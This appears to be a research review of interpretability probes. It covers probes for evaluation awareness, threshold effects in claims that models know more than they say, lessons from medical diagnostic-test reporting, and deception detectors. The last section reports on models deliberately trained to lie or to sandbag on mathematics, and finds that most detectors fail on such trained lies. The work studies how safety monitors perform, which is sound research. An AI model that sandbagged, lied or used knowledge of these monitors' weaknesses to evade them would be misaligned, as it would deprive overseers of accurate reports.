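| Family | Sizes | Correlations with size | Share of positive correlations | Variance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% |
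| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% |

The framing can reverse the trend in all three families, but the model's share of the variance differs widely between them. Most correlations in each family are positive, which suggests that scores tend to rise with size. This evidence is weak, though, because all 36 pairs in a family come from the same 12 paragraphs and the same few models.

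The size of the framing effect also depends on how varied the paragraphs are, and Noël wrote them to differ. They provide a different kind of contrast from the 203 yes-or-no questions in the published studies. So although the experiment shows that the recipe can produce either trend, rewording those questions might not have reversed the published trends.

### When a user's request looks like a benchmark

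*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested whether a probe detects evaluation or the layout of benchmark questions. Devbunova trained the probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from user requests of similar length. It labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests and none of the user requests. Devbunova then had another model rewrite user requests in the format of benchmark questions, for example with four answer options. The probe labelled 94.5% of these as tests. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect.

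Training on both formats in both classes lowered the error on the rewritten requests from 94.5% to 7.2%. Devbunova takes this as a sign that the probe had learned the context once format no longer distinguished the classes. But the two classes still came from different sources. The informal "test" prompts, for example, were the opening lines of dialogues from a benchmark. The new probe labelled all of them as tests, although a single line of conversation gives little sign of being one, so the probe may have recognised their source instead. Neither probe labelled any of 920 prompts from safety benchmarks as a test. Nguyen and colleagues' probe, on a different model, had labelled between 37% and 100% of the prompts in four deception tests as tests.

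The cues models rely on may change with size even if the scores don't. Singh and Chaudhary asked six models to decide whether prompts came from a test and to explain why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, at least 90% of the explanations cited the prompt's format or artificial-looking details. In the two largest models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, that share fell to between 60% and 66%, and about a third of the explanations cited the prompt's purpose or a benchmark the model recognised. These explanations may not describe how the models reached their answers.

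### Where the question stands

Nayan and colleagues provide the broadest check on the trend, with best-layer AUROCs for 36 model versions ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. AUROC rises with size in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, from 0.68 to 0.76 to 0.81, but falls from 0.86 to 0.70 in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 models. Across all 36 versions, the correlation between AUROC and the logarithm of model size is about −0.05. These unfolded scores come from a single contrast, so they can't settle whether evaluation awareness grows with size, but they don't support a general rise.

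Nayan and colleagues asked models directly whether a conversation came from a test. Larger models did better, but AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. On Devbunova's prompts, which separate format from context, the best model reached only 0.622, so part of the improvement may be better recognition of the format.

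Training can affect probe scores as well. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* followed two Olmo 3 models through their training and found that a probe could already separate test prompts from real ones in the base models. The probe's AUROC rose after the first stage of fine-tuning and then levelled off. When models from different families are compared, a difference in training can therefore look like an effect of size.

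The evidence supports only the claim that many open models have directions that separate common test prompts from user requests. These directions may represent what tests usually look like rather than the fact of being tested, and the evidence doesn't show whether either representation becomes stronger with model size.

Probe scores can follow regular trends when the measurement is better controlled. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 models from five families for six tasks, such as telling true statements from false ones. Their examples come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label, and each task has 36,000 test examples. On the true-or-false task, the error (1 − AUROC) fell from 0.18 to 0.056 as Qwen 2.5 grew from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Trends fitted to smaller models predicted the error of larger ones to within 0.02 in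 72% of cases.

Evaluation awareness was not one of the six tasks, and it would be hard to add because the text of a prompt may not show whether it is a test. Changing one word can make a true statement false, but a school maths problem reads the same whether it comes from a benchmark or from a pupil doing homework.

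## When does a probe show that a model knows more than it says?

Researchers argue that a model knows more than it says by comparing a probe with the model's own answers. They often score the probe by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, and the answers by accuracy, which is affected by how readily the model says "yes".

Suppose a model judges statements, half of them true. Its logit margin is the difference between its output scores for "yes" and "no", and the mean margins for true and false statements are two standard deviations apart (d′ = 2). But the model switches its answer at a margin three standard deviations below the midpoint between the two distributions. It therefore answers "yes" to almost every true statement and to 98% of the false ones, so its accuracy is 51%. The AUROC of the same margins is 0.92. A probe that copied the margin would seem to reveal a lot of hidden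 knowledge, although it would contain only information already in the model's output scores.

Comparing a probe's accuracy with the model's own isn't an equal comparison if only the probe is trained on labels. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether models represent which capabilities a request calls for. Across four models, probes classified 92.5% to 94.8% of requests correctly, while the models themselves scored 54% to 69% when shown four examples. But classifiers given only the text reached 83% to 86%, so much of the gap can be reproduced without access to activations. The probes had a clearer advantage over text classifiers on deceptively worded requests, where the probes scored 58% to 62% and the text classifiers 36% to 39%.

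### From 50% to 81% with one number

Villuri and colleagues measured how much of such a gap comes from the threshold. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion follows, YES or NO. The 1,200 trials use 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. Each of the resulting 600 texts appears once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differs by a single edit, usually to a negation.

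The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Its true and false positive rates were both 100%, which left d′ undefined. Nobody could tell from the answers alone whether the model fails to distinguish the two kinds of conclusion or says YES too readily.

A linear probe on layer 18 had an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures absent from its training data. How the layer was chosen hardly affected this score, since nested cross-validation picked layer 18 in all 30 folds and changed the AUROC by at most 0.001.

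Villuri and colleagues then scored the logit margin, which requires no training, in the same way and found an AUROC of 0.887. The margin is also a linear score. It is the dot product of the model's final activation and a fixed vector, the difference between the output weights for YES and NO, and the model answers YES if the result is positive. Comparing the probe with the margin therefore compares a direction fitted to the labels with the direction the model uses to answer.

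All 1,200 margins were positive, and their mean was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 structures, applied it to the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. Accuracy rose to 81.0%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well, and it requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are true.

Under the equal-spread model from signal detection theory, the best possible accuracy on a balanced test is Φ(d′/2). The margin's AUROC corresponds to a d′ of 1.71 and a best accuracy of 80%. The probe's AUROC corresponds to a d′ of 2.54 and a best accuracy of 90%, close to its actual accuracy of 89.8%. The misplaced threshold therefore accounts for 31 of the 40 percentage points between the model's answers and the probe, and the probe's better ranking accounts for the other 9.

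Prompting can move the threshold too. Four worked examples brought the mean margin to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero and raised accuracy to 82%, while the margin's AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold on the original margin could achieve, so reasoning probably improved the judgment itself. Across 90 combinations of model, wording and answer labels, accuracy was lower where the margins were further from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

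Dong and colleagues found that the criterion can also change by itself in larger models. They added a direction to the activations of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, which raised the share of cases in which it called a software tool from 37% to 55% and lowered the criterion, c, from 0.39 to −0.13. Training four models to imitate steered copies of themselves also shifted the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity. However, Cacioli found that raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, changed both the criterion and sensitivity.

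A corrected threshold is reliable only for similar prompts. When Villuri and colleagues applied theirs to a different wording of the question, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the margins had a similar offset and 63% to 75% if the offsets differed by two standard deviations. Probes have the same weakness. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026), probes that classify whether a prompt contains the evidence needed to answer a question ranked new scenarios well but needed a new threshold to reach a balanced accuracy of about 0.9.

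### What remains in larger models

The gap between probe and margin shrinks with model size:

| Parameters | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy with a fitted threshold | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50.0% | 81.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 |
| 4 billion | 93.2% | 92.7% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 |
| 8 billion | 84.8% | 94.2% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 |

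The largest model's written answers are less accurate than the mid-sized model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contain neither YES nor NO. Comparing the probe with these replies would make a failure to follow instructions look like hidden knowledge.

Some of the gap's shrinkage is a ceiling effect. The gap falls by 90% in AUROC but by only 60% when converted to d′, from about 0.8 to 0.3. However, when Villuri and colleagues measured d′ directly, the gap disappeared at 4 billion parameters, where the model's own direction and the best probe direction both scored 3.74. In the smallest model, they scored 1.72 and 2.28. The probe could still correct some mistakes, since it was right on 63% of the 82 trials that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong.

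It is also unclear how much logic the probe detects. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still recognised true conclusions with an AUROC of 0.817, because many of the false ones are implausible by themselves. The premises matter most when the false conclusion uses the same words but swaps who does what to whom, where the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

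### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may carry no information:

| Diagnosis | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new threshold |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
| Absent | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Neither of these |

The scheme was tested on a maze task that rules out plausibility as a clue. An ant follows instructions such as "move 3 units left", and the model has to answer whether the ant ends up at a given position. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone doesn't indicate the answer, and a probe given only the position scored 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time.

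On paths of four to six steps, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581. Villuri and colleagues classify the signal as absent here, but a faint one may remain, since a useless probe would rarely exceed 0.53 on 1,600 independent trials. On paths of two or three steps, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This gap of 0.118 is larger than the one in the logic task, and the margin's separation, measured in d′, is less than half the probe's. Changing the threshold could close little of this gap. The threshold explains most of the gap in the logic task, so the short mazes come closer to concealment.

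The scheme doesn't cover margins that rank cases in reverse. When Villuri and colleagues asked for arbitrary letters instead of YES and NO, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one arrangement. The model separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but attached the wrong letters to them, and no choice of threshold can correct that.

Laubrock objects to the threshold account in general because a bias towards one answer shifts every case equally, so it can't push a ranking below chance. He asked six models, before and after the training that turns them into assistants, whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds well, but the models' answers often ranked them in reverse, and assistant training lowered the answers' d′ by 0.34 on average. Word counts also separated these texts, so the probes may have relied on vocabulary.

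Laubrock's experiment with negated statements is stronger evidence that a model can fail to use what it represents. Probes distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, yet several models answered poorly until they were trained as assistants. Laubrock copied activations between the versions of a model from before and after this training. He found that, from the middle layers onward, the improvement came from the tokens after the statement, where the model uses the statement to produce an answer.

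### When models write their own answers

In much of the earlier work on hidden knowledge, models write answers freely and a probe predicts which are correct. Villuri and colleagues repeated this design by having models write the conclusions themselves and two other language models judge them. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.818, while a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as length and format, reached 0.947. Visible features predicted correctness well because the models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions.

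Poor labels can add to the problem. When Villuri and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the expected keywords, the probe scored 0.856 and the visible features 0.870. Keyword overlap depends partly on how an answer looks, so visible features can predict it. When they do so about as well as the probe, the probe's score can't establish that the activations contain further knowledge, though they still might.

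A probe can also be compared with a baseline that uses the model's uncertainty about its next words, which requires no access to activations. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) uses probes to predict which physics problems expose a model's sensitivity to shortcuts. The probe beat a word-count classifier by 0.11 in AUROC, but beat a classifier fitted to the entropy of the model's output by only 0.033, with an interval that includes zero (−0.074 to 0.141).

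### Hidden facts about Volvo buses

The best-known evidence for hidden knowledge avoids the threshold problem. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions each, covering who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct one if it was missing, and used another language model to mark them all.

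"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" defines a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing correct and incorrect answers to the same question and measuring the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. This is the AUROC for that question, except that ties count as misses. The paper calculates this share with four scores. Three use only the model's output: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked. The fourth is a linear probe on the activations for the question and answer.

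One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles a BMW engine's. Gemma 2 9B was tested on two correct answers and four wrong ones, which form eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of generating them put the correct answer higher in three pairs. Ranking by its probability of calling them correct did so in five, and ranking by the probe's score did so in all eight.

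The probe beat the best output score in all 12 combinations of model and question type, by a relative 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. A relative gap of 40% would mean, for example, that the probe orders 70% of pairs correctly when the output score orders 50% correctly.

A misplaced threshold can't produce the result in *Inside-Out*, because it doesn't affect how the answers to a question are ranked. The explanation for the 0.6-billion-parameter model that always says YES therefore doesn't apply to that result.

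The comparison is also unequal because the probe learned from labelled answers to 2,000 questions of the same four types, while the output scores involved no training. Some of the probe's advantage could come from learning what correct answers to such questions look like. A fairer baseline would use the same labels to combine the three output scores, or to train a classifier on the text of the question and answer. Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge as an advantage over every possible score based on the output, so testing three of them isn't enough to establish it.

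The wording of the prompt used for the strongest output score may matter too. The model has to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect, and such letters reversed the margins in Villuri and colleagues' experiment. That evidently didn't happen here, because this score beat the other two throughout, but the letters could still weaken it. Having the model reply in words instead would show by how much.

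Some of the results are hard to explain by the probe's training alone. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The lists of candidates for the marriage questions averaged more than 200 different answers, so luck would rarely put the right one first. The probe helped only a little in choosing among answers that the models did produce. It raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, while picking the answer with the highest probability gave 22.3%. Gekhman and colleagues didn't include their strongest output score in this comparison.

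### Reading one model to predict another

Even a fair comparison doesn't establish whether a probe detects knowledge specific to the model being probed. The probe may predict the model's success by recognising easy questions, which a probe on another model's activations would do just as well. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They took the activations at the end of each question, before any answer, and trained probes on either a model's own activations or a different model's to predict whether that model would answer correctly.

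On full test sets, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage for factual or mathematical questions. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. On those questions, signs that one model will succeed also predict that the other will, so the agreement could hide private knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

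On these, a model's own activations did better for facts but not for mathematics. With a fourth, larger model added as a rival source, the three models' advantage was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew with depth, which would fit each model retrieving its own stored facts.

A model's own probe has only a small advantage over the other model's, and the published gaps imply that it scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the questions where the models disagreed. The test also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage, because any sign of that model's success on these questions points to the wrong answer. The result still suggests that activations contain some information specific to the model, but it also means that most of what such probes predict on an ordinary test set isn't specific to that model.

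### Detecting an error without predicting failure

A model may represent a fact that has little influence on what it does. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* tests this by replacing an earlier answer in multi-step arithmetic problems with a wrong one. Probes recognised the altered problems with AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.997 in five models (counting one model with and without extended reasoning as two). Keeping all versions of a problem in the same fold changed the AUROCs by at most 0.003, and the probes still scored above 0.91 on kinds of error absent from their training data.

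The researchers then used the same probes to predict whether the model would get the altered problem wrong after solving the original. The AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.53, which is close to chance. A monitor built on such a probe would detect that the context contains an error, but could not predict whether the error will make the final answer wrong.

This result is narrow because the probes were trained to detect errors. Every problem in the second test contains an error, so that training gave the probes little basis for ranking the problems. A probe trained to predict failure might do better. The test is also small and could miss a modest signal. The models solved only 13% to 31% of the original problems, and the reported percentages are consistent with about 86 problems per condition, so each model could have at most a few dozen failures.

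Removing the error provides more direct evidence. When the researchers had the model redo the altered step, the probe's alarm rate fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve. The direction the probe detects is therefore probably not the immediate cause of the wrong answers.

The evidence about what the models say is also weak. Without extended reasoning the models never hedged, and with it they hedged only 1% to 2% of the time. Their stated confidence clustered at the two extremes, and the best measure of uncertainty in their output detected altered problems with an AUROC of at most 0.694. But these measures don't replace asking the model whether an earlier step contains a mistake and scoring the logit margin. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether the knowledge is concealed or would appear in the output if someone asked the right question.

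### Suspicion that the model does not voice

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a probe that separated a benchmark's prompts from ordinary user requests barely predicted which replies would mention being tested. The researchers built the probe from 16 pairs of short prompts about talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. They then collected three replies to each of 1,000 benchmark prompts and had another language model rate how much suspicion of being tested each reply expressed, on a scale from 0 to 3.

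The correlation between probe and rating stayed below 0.19, but this understates their relationship because almost all ratings are zero. For Qwen3-32B, only 5.3% of the replies were rated above zero. If each reply counts as one observation, even a perfect ranking would give a correlation of only 0.39, and the reported peak of 0.188 corresponds to a folded AUROC of about 0.74. Random directions reach about 0.67 with the same choice of layer, which makes 0.74 less impressive. In four of the six models, the probe's peak was lower than that of the random directions.

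The probe may have learned to tell where prompts came from, not whether they were tests or real use. For one model, Nemotron3-49B, scores averaged over all tokens ranked the test prompts in reverse, with an AUROC of about 0.3. A threshold and sign chosen on mathematics and trivia benchmarks therefore failed on the honesty benchmark used for testing.

Ratings of voiced suspicion also depend on the judge's instructions. Under a second set of instructions, with a scale from 0 to 100, the judge rated 57% to 67% of replies from the Olmo 3 models after assistant training above zero, compared with 3% to 6% under the first set. The researchers read 80 replies that were rated highly only under the second set, and four mentioned a test. The rest mostly discussed the role or instructions the model had received. The probe predicted neither set of ratings better than a random direction did.

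Pushing activations along the probe direction still changed what the models wrote, raising the average suspicion rating by up to 0.2 points in Olmo3-32B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B. The direction can therefore influence a model's words, even though natural variation along it from prompt to prompt predicts little about them. But the strongest pushes were as large as a typical activation, and at some settings Qwen3-32B returned nothing.

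## What have medical test studies learned about reporting accuracy?

Medical researchers noticed decades ago that a new test can look excellent in its first studies and then do much worse in ordinary patients. One example is carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that some tumours release into the blood. In 1969, researchers found raised levels in 35 of 36 people with advanced cancer of the colon or rectum and much lower levels in healthy people. CEA looked promising for diagnosis and perhaps for screening. Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett recount in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature* that its accuracy "plummeted" when later studies included early cancers and patients with other bowel disorders. Doctors stopped using it for diagnosis and screening, and kept it only as one part of follow-up for patients already known to have the disease.

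Livingstone, Hampson and colleagues (1974), in *Carcinoembryonic Antigen in the Diagnosis and Management of Colorectal Carcinoma*, measured CEA in 137 patients before surgery. The test was positive in 79% of patients with the most advanced tumours, 60% and 54% at the two middle stages, and 14% at the earliest stage, where screening would help most. Even the 79% is well below the first study's 97%, which has a 95% interval from 86% to nearly 100%. Cancer stage is therefore probably not the only difference between the two studies.

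Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, reviewed CEA and other tests that had seemed promising at first but later disappointed doctors, and identified two main causes. Early studies often included too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. Medical researchers now call this problem spectrum bias or the spectrum effect. Researchers also did not always keep the test reading separate from the diagnosis, so one could influence the other.

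The spectrum effect applies to AUROC because AUROC is an average over pairs of positives and negatives. Suppose a test separates advanced cancers from healthy people by three standard deviations and early cancers from healthy people by one. Under the equal-spread model, its AUROC is 0.98 for advanced cancers and 0.76 for early ones. A study with equal numbers of both would find an AUROC of 0.87, and changing the proportion of early cancers could move the result anywhere between 0.76 and 0.98.

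### How much easy cases add

The simplest way to study a test is to recruit one group of people known to be sick and another known to be healthy. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a teaching chapter, explains that this case–control design tends to select people whose condition is more clear-cut than in practice. Severe cases raise the true positive rate, and healthy volunteers lower the false positive rate.

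Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, estimated the size of this effect from 184 studies of 218 tests. They measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in sick people divided by the odds in healthy people. A test with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% has odds of 4 and 0.25, giving a ratio of 16. They compared studies with a given flaw to studies of the same test without it. If the flawed studies have three times the diagnostic odds ratio of the others, the relative diagnostic odds ratio is 3.

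In 2006, a second team did the same with 487 studies from 31 other meta-analyses. The last column of the table shows how the example test, with its rates of 80% and 20%, would appear in a study with each feature if the error were spread evenly over both rates:

| Feature of the study | Year | Relative diagnostic odds ratio (95% interval) | Apparent true / false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients and a separate control group | 1999 | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 87% / 13% |
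| Different reference tests for positive and negative results | 1999 | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | 86% / 14% |
| Test criteria not described | 1999 | 1.7 (1.1–2.5) | 84% / 16% |
| Reference test read with knowledge of the result | 1999 | 1.3 (1.0–1.9) | 82% / 18% |
| Severe cases and healthy controls | 2006 | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) | 90% / 10% |
| Data collected after the tests | 2006 | 1.6 (1.1–2.2) | 83% / 17% |
| Patients not enrolled consecutively | 2006 | 1.5 (1.0–2.1) | 83% / 17% |
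| Patients chosen because doctors had referred them for the test | 2006 | 0.5 (0.3–0.9) | 74% / 26% |

A relative ratio of 3.0 would raise an AUROC of 0.88 to about 0.95 under the equal-spread model. The larger figure of 4.9 is much less certain because only five studies, in two of the meta-analyses, compared severe cases with healthy controls. The inflation was large for a blood test for bacterial infection but much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. The evidence against separate control groups therefore comes mainly from the 1999 result, although *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* also found consistent evidence that the case–control design affects accuracy.

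Unrepresentative patients can also make a test look worse. The 2006 team suggested that doctors may skip a test both when they already strongly suspect a disease and when they see no sign of one. The patients referred for the test would then be mostly doubtful cases.

*Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis* gives an example using AUROC. Presepsin is a blood marker for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In six trials whose controls included healthy people, the pooled AUROC was 0.90. In four trials whose controls all had similar inflammation but no infection, it was 0.85. The gap is in the expected direction, but nobody tested it for significance, and the trials may have differed in other ways.

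The relative odds ratio can also fail to reveal a flaw that raises both rates, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out. Suppose researchers apply the example test to 100 sick and 100 healthy people, but confirm the diagnosis only for those who test positive and half of those who test negative. They will count 80 of 90 sick people and 20 of 60 healthy people as positive, so the rates will be 89% and 33% instead of 80% and 20%. The diagnostic odds ratio is 16 either way. This may be why neither study found a consistent effect of incomplete checking.

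### Checklists for reporting and for judging bias

Readers can spot such flaws only if an article describes how the researchers did the study. To make these descriptions more complete, a group of researchers and journal editors drew up a list of items to report, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD), in 2003. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) updated the list to 30 items. Its premise is that a test's true and false positive rates vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had, so readers need to know where the patients came from and what the test is for. Authors also have to state their hypotheses, because without a specific hypothesis it is easy to interpret almost any result generously.

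A decade later, Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) published the version for artificial intelligence, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist has 40 items. Authors have to state where the data came from, who labelled it and how experienced they were, and how many examples were used for training, validation and testing. They also have to describe how any external test set differs from the training data, and whether the mix of cases matches the population in which the system will be used.

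A badly designed study can still satisfy a reporting checklist, for instance by stating that it compared severe cases with healthy volunteers. EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* therefore tells reviewers not to judge quality with STARD, and recommends tools such as QUADAS-2. Reviewers using QUADAS-2 rate the risk of bias as high, low or unclear in four areas: the selection of patients, the conduct of the test, the reference standard, and the flow of patients through the study (*Dried blood spots PCR assays to screen congenital cytomegalovirus infection*). *Diagnosis of temporomandibular disorders using artificial intelligence technologies* applied QUADAS-2 to 17 studies of AI systems that diagnose jaw-joint disorders. Six had a high risk of bias in patient selection because of their case–control design, and 13 had an unclear risk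 in the conduct of the test because they gave no information about thresholds.

TRIPOD+AI covers prediction models, which combine several measurements into an estimate such as a probability of disease. PROBAST+AI is its companion for judging bias. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* recommends TRIPOD+AI for reporting how researchers developed a model and STARD for reporting how its results compare with a reference standard. A probe would fall under both, because researchers fit its weights to data and then use it as a test.

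### What the main items prevent

STARD requires authors to say whether they took a consecutive series of patients, a random sample or whoever was convenient. In a consecutive series, researchers include everyone who meets the criteria during a given period, so they can't leave out the difficult cases. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) followed STARD-AI and used all 339 eligible biopsy slides from one hospital in the Kurdistan region of Iraq over about eleven years. Three AI models trained on Scandinavian slides to grade tumours separated cancer from benign tissue with AUROCs of 0.916 to 0.966, so a test can keep a high score on a representative sample from a new place.

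Authors must also say whether they fixed the threshold beforehand, because a threshold chosen on the test data makes a test look more accurate than it is, as the 2008 simulations showed. They must also give the intended sample size and explain how they chose it. Muhammad Ali and colleagues state that they included every available case and made no formal sample size calculation, so readers at least know that the team didn't stop collecting when the results looked good.

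Blinding means that whoever reads the test doesn't know the diagnosis and whoever makes the diagnosis doesn't know the test result. Jaeschke and colleagues say it is needed because, in their own practice, doctors who have seen a lump on a CT scan then also see it on a chest X-ray that had looked clear before.

Problems arise when some patients don't receive the reference standard, the procedure that supplies the diagnosis. Jaeschke and colleagues describe a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The reference standard was an angiogram, an X-ray of the lung's blood vessels that carries some risk. Doctors did angiograms on 92% of patients with suspicious scans but only 69% of those with reassuring ones. When high- and intermediate-probability scans are counted as positive, the false positive rate among patients with usable angiograms is 48% (231 of 480).

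The investigators then followed 150 patients who had reassuring scans but no conclusive angiogram. None received treatment, and none developed signs of a clot within a year. Counting them as healthy lowers the false positive rate to 231 of 630, or 37%. Jaeschke and colleagues consider this the better estimate, and it probably is. But this correction applies a second reference standard only to people with negative results, and Lijmer and colleagues found a relative odds ratio of 2.2 for that practice. A scan that missed a small clot would count as a correct negative if the clot dissolved by itself.

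STARD also requires the full two-by-two table, which gives the number of positive and negative results among people with and without the condition. *Bayesian Inference for Incomplete 2 × 2 Diagnostic Tables* (Antonijevic, Sitalo and Vidakovic, 2026) gives two examples of what readers lose without it. One study tested an AI system that looks for bleeding in the brain on 620 emergency scans. The system flagged 122 scans, and 105 of them showed bleeding, but the article doesn't say how many bleeds it missed. If it missed none, its true positive rate would be 100% and its false positive rate 3.3%. If it missed 35, the rates would be 75% and 3.5%. Readers can therefore estimate the false positive rate closely from the published numbers, but not the true positive rate.

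In the other example, doctors took a tissue sample only from the 243 patients whose brush test for oral cancer was abnormal, and confirmed cancer or precancerous changes in 93. Nobody checked the patients with normal results, so the number of missed cases is unknown. Similarly, if a probe's operators reviewed only the conversations it flags, they would learn what share of the alarms are true, but not how many cases the probe misses.

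### Did the checklists improve reporting?

Bossuyt and colleagues cite an average gain of 1.4 items per article after the first STARD list, which they call modest. Journals can require more. *Radiology* made the checklist compulsory in 2016, and Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023), in *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use* STARD, compared 39 of its articles from 2015 with 27 from 2019. The median rose from 18.0 to 19.5 of the 29 items they scored, with large differences between items:

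| Item | Articles reporting it, 2015 | Articles reporting it, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram of how many patients entered and left the study | 38% | 96% |
| Consecutive, random or convenience sample | 56% | 93% |
| Threshold of the test, and whether fixed beforehand | 59% | 70% |
| Reference standard in enough detail to repeat it | 62% | 63% |
| Whether those applying the reference standard knew the test result | 26% | 37% |
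| Intended sample size and its basis | 5% | 11% |
| Full two-by-two table | 5% | 11% |
| Accuracy with an interval | 95% | 100% |

Reporting of the diagram and the type of sample improved most, and both are easy to add when writing up a finished study. An intended sample size is harder to supply afterwards if nobody planned one. The two-by-two table is also easy to add, but almost nobody included it. The comparison has no control journal, and the updated list appeared only in October 2015, so some of the improvement might have happened without a requirement to use the list.

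Compliance elsewhere is similar or worse. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 studies of bedside ultrasound reported an average of 19.7 of 30 items, and only five mentioned following STARD. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a review of cancer research, found that 48 of 56 studies followed no reporting guideline. Because these surveys count reported items, they don't show whether published accuracy figures have become less inflated, which was the original problem.

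### Prompted lies and trained lies

Most datasets for deception probes resemble the case–control design. Researchers instruct a model to be honest in one set of prompts and to deceive in another, so the two sets are separate from the start and every case is clear-cut.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether detectors that recognise prompted lies also recognise lies that a model has been trained to tell. For the prompted lies, Cooney and colleagues took trivia questions that a model answers correctly when asked neutrally, and used pressure, role-play or direct instructions to make it lie. They did this with 31 open models of 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For the trained lies, they fine-tuned two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters into 13 "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a fault to study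 it. Some of these use the user's gender in their answers but deny knowing it, and another does badly at mathematics on purpose.

On prompted lies, the two probes and a classifier based on the model's output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on the models from which the organisms were made. On the trained lies, most of that accuracy disappeared:

| Detector | What it uses | Median balanced accuracy on trained lies |
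|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's probe | Activations during the reply | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations after the follow-up question "did you lie?" | 0.65 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | Probabilities of answers to unrelated questions | 0.50 |
| Reasoning judge | The model's written reasoning | 0.82 |

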